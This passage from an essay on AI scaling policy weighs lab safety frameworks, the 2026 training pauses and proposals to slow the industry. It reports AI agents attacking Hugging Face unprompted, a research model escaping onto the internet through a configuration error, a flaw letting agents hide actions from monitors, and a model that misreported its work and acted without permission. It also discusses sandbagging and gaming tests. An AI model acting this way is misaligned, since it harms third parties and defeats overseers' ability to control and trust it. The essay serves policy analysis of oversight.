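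These thresholds don't depend on whether people can still judge the system's work. An assistant could write pump software that nobody understood and stay below all of them. The 2025 framework listed sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) as an area where OpenAI was still developing tests, even though sandbagging could make a model appear to be below a threshold it had passed.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, came closer to the small-steps argument by committing the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months. The 2024 version allowed six months' worth of improvements after pretraining to accumulate before another test. At a four-month doubling time, that raises the growth between tests from 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold.

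The policy also included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped it in a rewrite that took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This weakens the premise that developers will wait, especially in a close race.

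### What the pauses of 2026 were for

Developers did stop or delay work several times later that year. The pauses began after July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Some of the decisions that followed gave people time to judge a model, while others mainly repaired security:

| Decision | What prompted it | Main purpose |
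|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks, August | The Hugging Face attack and signs that its Astra model might reach Critical in cybersecurity | Security and monitoring |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run, August | The same | Judgement |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | A research model's escape onto the internet | Security |
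| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | Judgement |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run, November | No incident, according to Anthropic | Both |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the two weeks in August to strengthen its training environments and extend its monitoring. It kept the largest run on hold for longer so that it could do smaller runs first and gather more evidence of alignment. This is close to the small-steps method, since people study a small version before they commit to a big one. OpenAI started the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold, so the extra time was short.

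In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. This was a reasonable response to an escape, but tighter containment doesn't help anyone judge whether a model's work is good. Later in October, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

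The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from that pause. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further training.

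This is the best example of a check working as the small-steps argument requires. Less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, its planned successor had got worse in two ways that OpenAI cared about, and OpenAI noticed before releasing it. The case also shows that a modest step can weaken earlier corrections, though the cause may have been the particular training rather than greater capability. People could also recognise these failures, unlike a subtle fault in the pump software.

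### Safety cases before training

On 29 September OpenAI proposed guidelines for deciding whether reinforcement learning is safe to carry out. They are based on the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear power plants. The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

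Containment is mostly security work, but some of the other proposals concern how developers judge a model. Developers would avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tests. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and would have to stop training if that rate reached a set level. They would hide the model's reasoning from automated graders so that training wouldn't teach the model to make its reasoning look good.

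The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave out pretraining, where a model forms many of its concepts. OpenAI also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to write as rigorously as in aviation because each new level of capability adds complexity. This is a problem even when capability grows in small steps, because evidence from one level may be a poor guide to the next.

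By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. It also said that the company now trained frontier models without live internet access. The reviews limit what an unchecked model can reach, but not how much more capable it is than the previous model.

### Proposals to slow the whole industry

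A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, therefore argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should slow down so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable group of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face could do enormous damage. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

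Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive people well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, though he isn't asking companies to stop training. This supports small steps over a single long halt, since each new model lets researchers study a system closer to the dangerous ones.

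Other companies welcomed the proposal. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to let in outside evaluators too. Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessment, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that regulators could block training as well as release if they judged the risks unacceptable. That power would make waiting compulsory,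 which a company's own pledge can't do.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. If horizons double every four months, they grow by about 27% in six weeks. The delay gives people more time before the next increase in capability but doesn't make that increase smaller.

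OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how much smarter AI becomes than people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Because these limits would apply to the capability gap itself, a company couldn't satisfy them just by taking many small steps. To pass the first threshold, a company would have to show that people can still monitor its models. That test fits the purpose better than a fixed waiting period, because a review might take a week for one model and a year for another. OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.
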